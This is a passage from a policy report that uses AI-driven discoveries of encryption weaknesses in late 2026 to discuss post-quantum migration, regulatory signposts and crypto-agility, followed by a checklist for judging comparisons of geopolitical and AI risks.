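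The Cabinet Office has something similar for emergencies already under way. Its internal plans for each catastrophic risk include rough thresholds for when it should take over the response from the department in charge. The finance ministry would have to agree in advance to similar thresholds for spending, since a department cannot act on a signpost if it has to wait for the next annual budget.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

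In December 2026, governments and banks had to speed up a plan they had made for a different threat. Banks and websites protect data with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody has built one, but spies can copy encrypted data now and read it when someone does. Woollacott (2026) reported in September that this tactic was a leading concern for security agencies (*G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*).

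NIST, the US standards agency, had already approved "post-quantum" algorithms based on different mathematical problems, and governments had given organisations years to adopt them. A 2026 executive order moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NCSC's 2025 timetable gave British organisations until 2035.

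By the summer, there were signs that AI might weaken encryption before quantum computers did. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because organisations were already replacing their algorithms.

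On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up the replacement immediately. It mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affected some encryption in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

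OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. Without these details, people online spread rumours that much of the internet and the banking system would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

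Anthropic had added to the confusion earlier that week by publishing separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. It had found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Organisations therefore had to move to new algorithms while accepting that they might one day have to replace those too. Otto reports that security specialists responded by stressing "crypto-agility", meaning knowing where an organisation uses each algorithm and being able to replace it without disrupting the business.

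Crypto-agility, for example, is useful in many scenarios. Banks need it whether a quantum computer, an AI model or a human mathematician finds the next weakness. Much of the preparation for quantum computers was therefore also useful against AI, even though the deadlines were set for a slower threat.

The two AI companies brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. British banks got a less clear message. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported on 2 December that regulators wanted contingency plans but had left the migration deadlines unchanged. The Bank of England told lenders the same day to move as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026), which cited Reuters. Both accounts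 can be true, since supervisors can push banks to move faster without changing a formal deadline.

Replacing encryption sooner shortens the period in which stolen data could be useful. Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for seven years. If the bank finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, the last records it sent under the old system must stay safe until the end of 2037. If it finishes in mid-2027, they must stay safe only until mid-2034. Nothing can protect records that spies have already copied, which is a strong argument against waiting for the full details.

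Changing encryption too quickly is also risky, because a failed change, like a rushed software repair, could stop payments as effectively as an attack. Richard Horne of the NCSC asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up the change, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

Ministers outside the US also had to decide how far to trust evidence they could not inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the subject, and Johnson reports that they argued against restricting American companies' cryptographic research. But according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was real and saw no immediate threat. Their confirmation was enough to justify listing every system that uses the older algorithms, which banks would have had to do anyway. The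 missing details matter more for deciding how much disruption to accept in order to move faster.

The episode also shows how a signpost can be too narrow. A regulator that planned to speed up only when quantum computers reached a certain size would have had no reason to act in December. A better signpost would be any credible evidence that current encryption is weaker than experts thought, whatever the cause. The July results affected no system in use, but they could have prompted regulators to check whether their deadlines still made sense.

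### A checklist for judging a comparison

Someone reading a comparison of geopolitical and AI risks can use these questions to judge how well its authors did the work:

- Do the probabilities cover the same length of time, and do the losses include the same kinds of harm? A five-year chance of an AI catastrophe is not comparable with a one-year chance of war until someone converts it.
- Where did each number come from? Past events, a trusted model and expert opinion deserve different amounts of confidence, even if all three produce a figure of 5%.
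- Does the comparison show the range of expert estimates, and the point within that range at which the recommendation would change?
- Which scenarios did the authors leave out, and do they give a reason that others can check?
- Does it compare protections as well as threats? A smaller danger may deserve more money if there is a cheap and effective way to reduce it.
- Did anyone test the shocks together? The authors should also have checked whether two plans rely on the same supplier, reserve or emergency staff.
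- Does the spending prevent future harm, or compensate people for harm that has already happened? Adding the two together makes a country look better prepared than it is.
- Did the authors choose their decision rule before they saw which option it favoured?
- Could anyone without a stake in the answer check the evidence? When secrecy prevents this, the authors should say which of their recommendations would still make sense if the secret evidence turned out to be weaker than they believed.
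- What would make them change the plan? A good answer names the sign, the person who watches for it, the action that follows and the money set aside to pay for it. "We will keep the situation under review" includes none of these.
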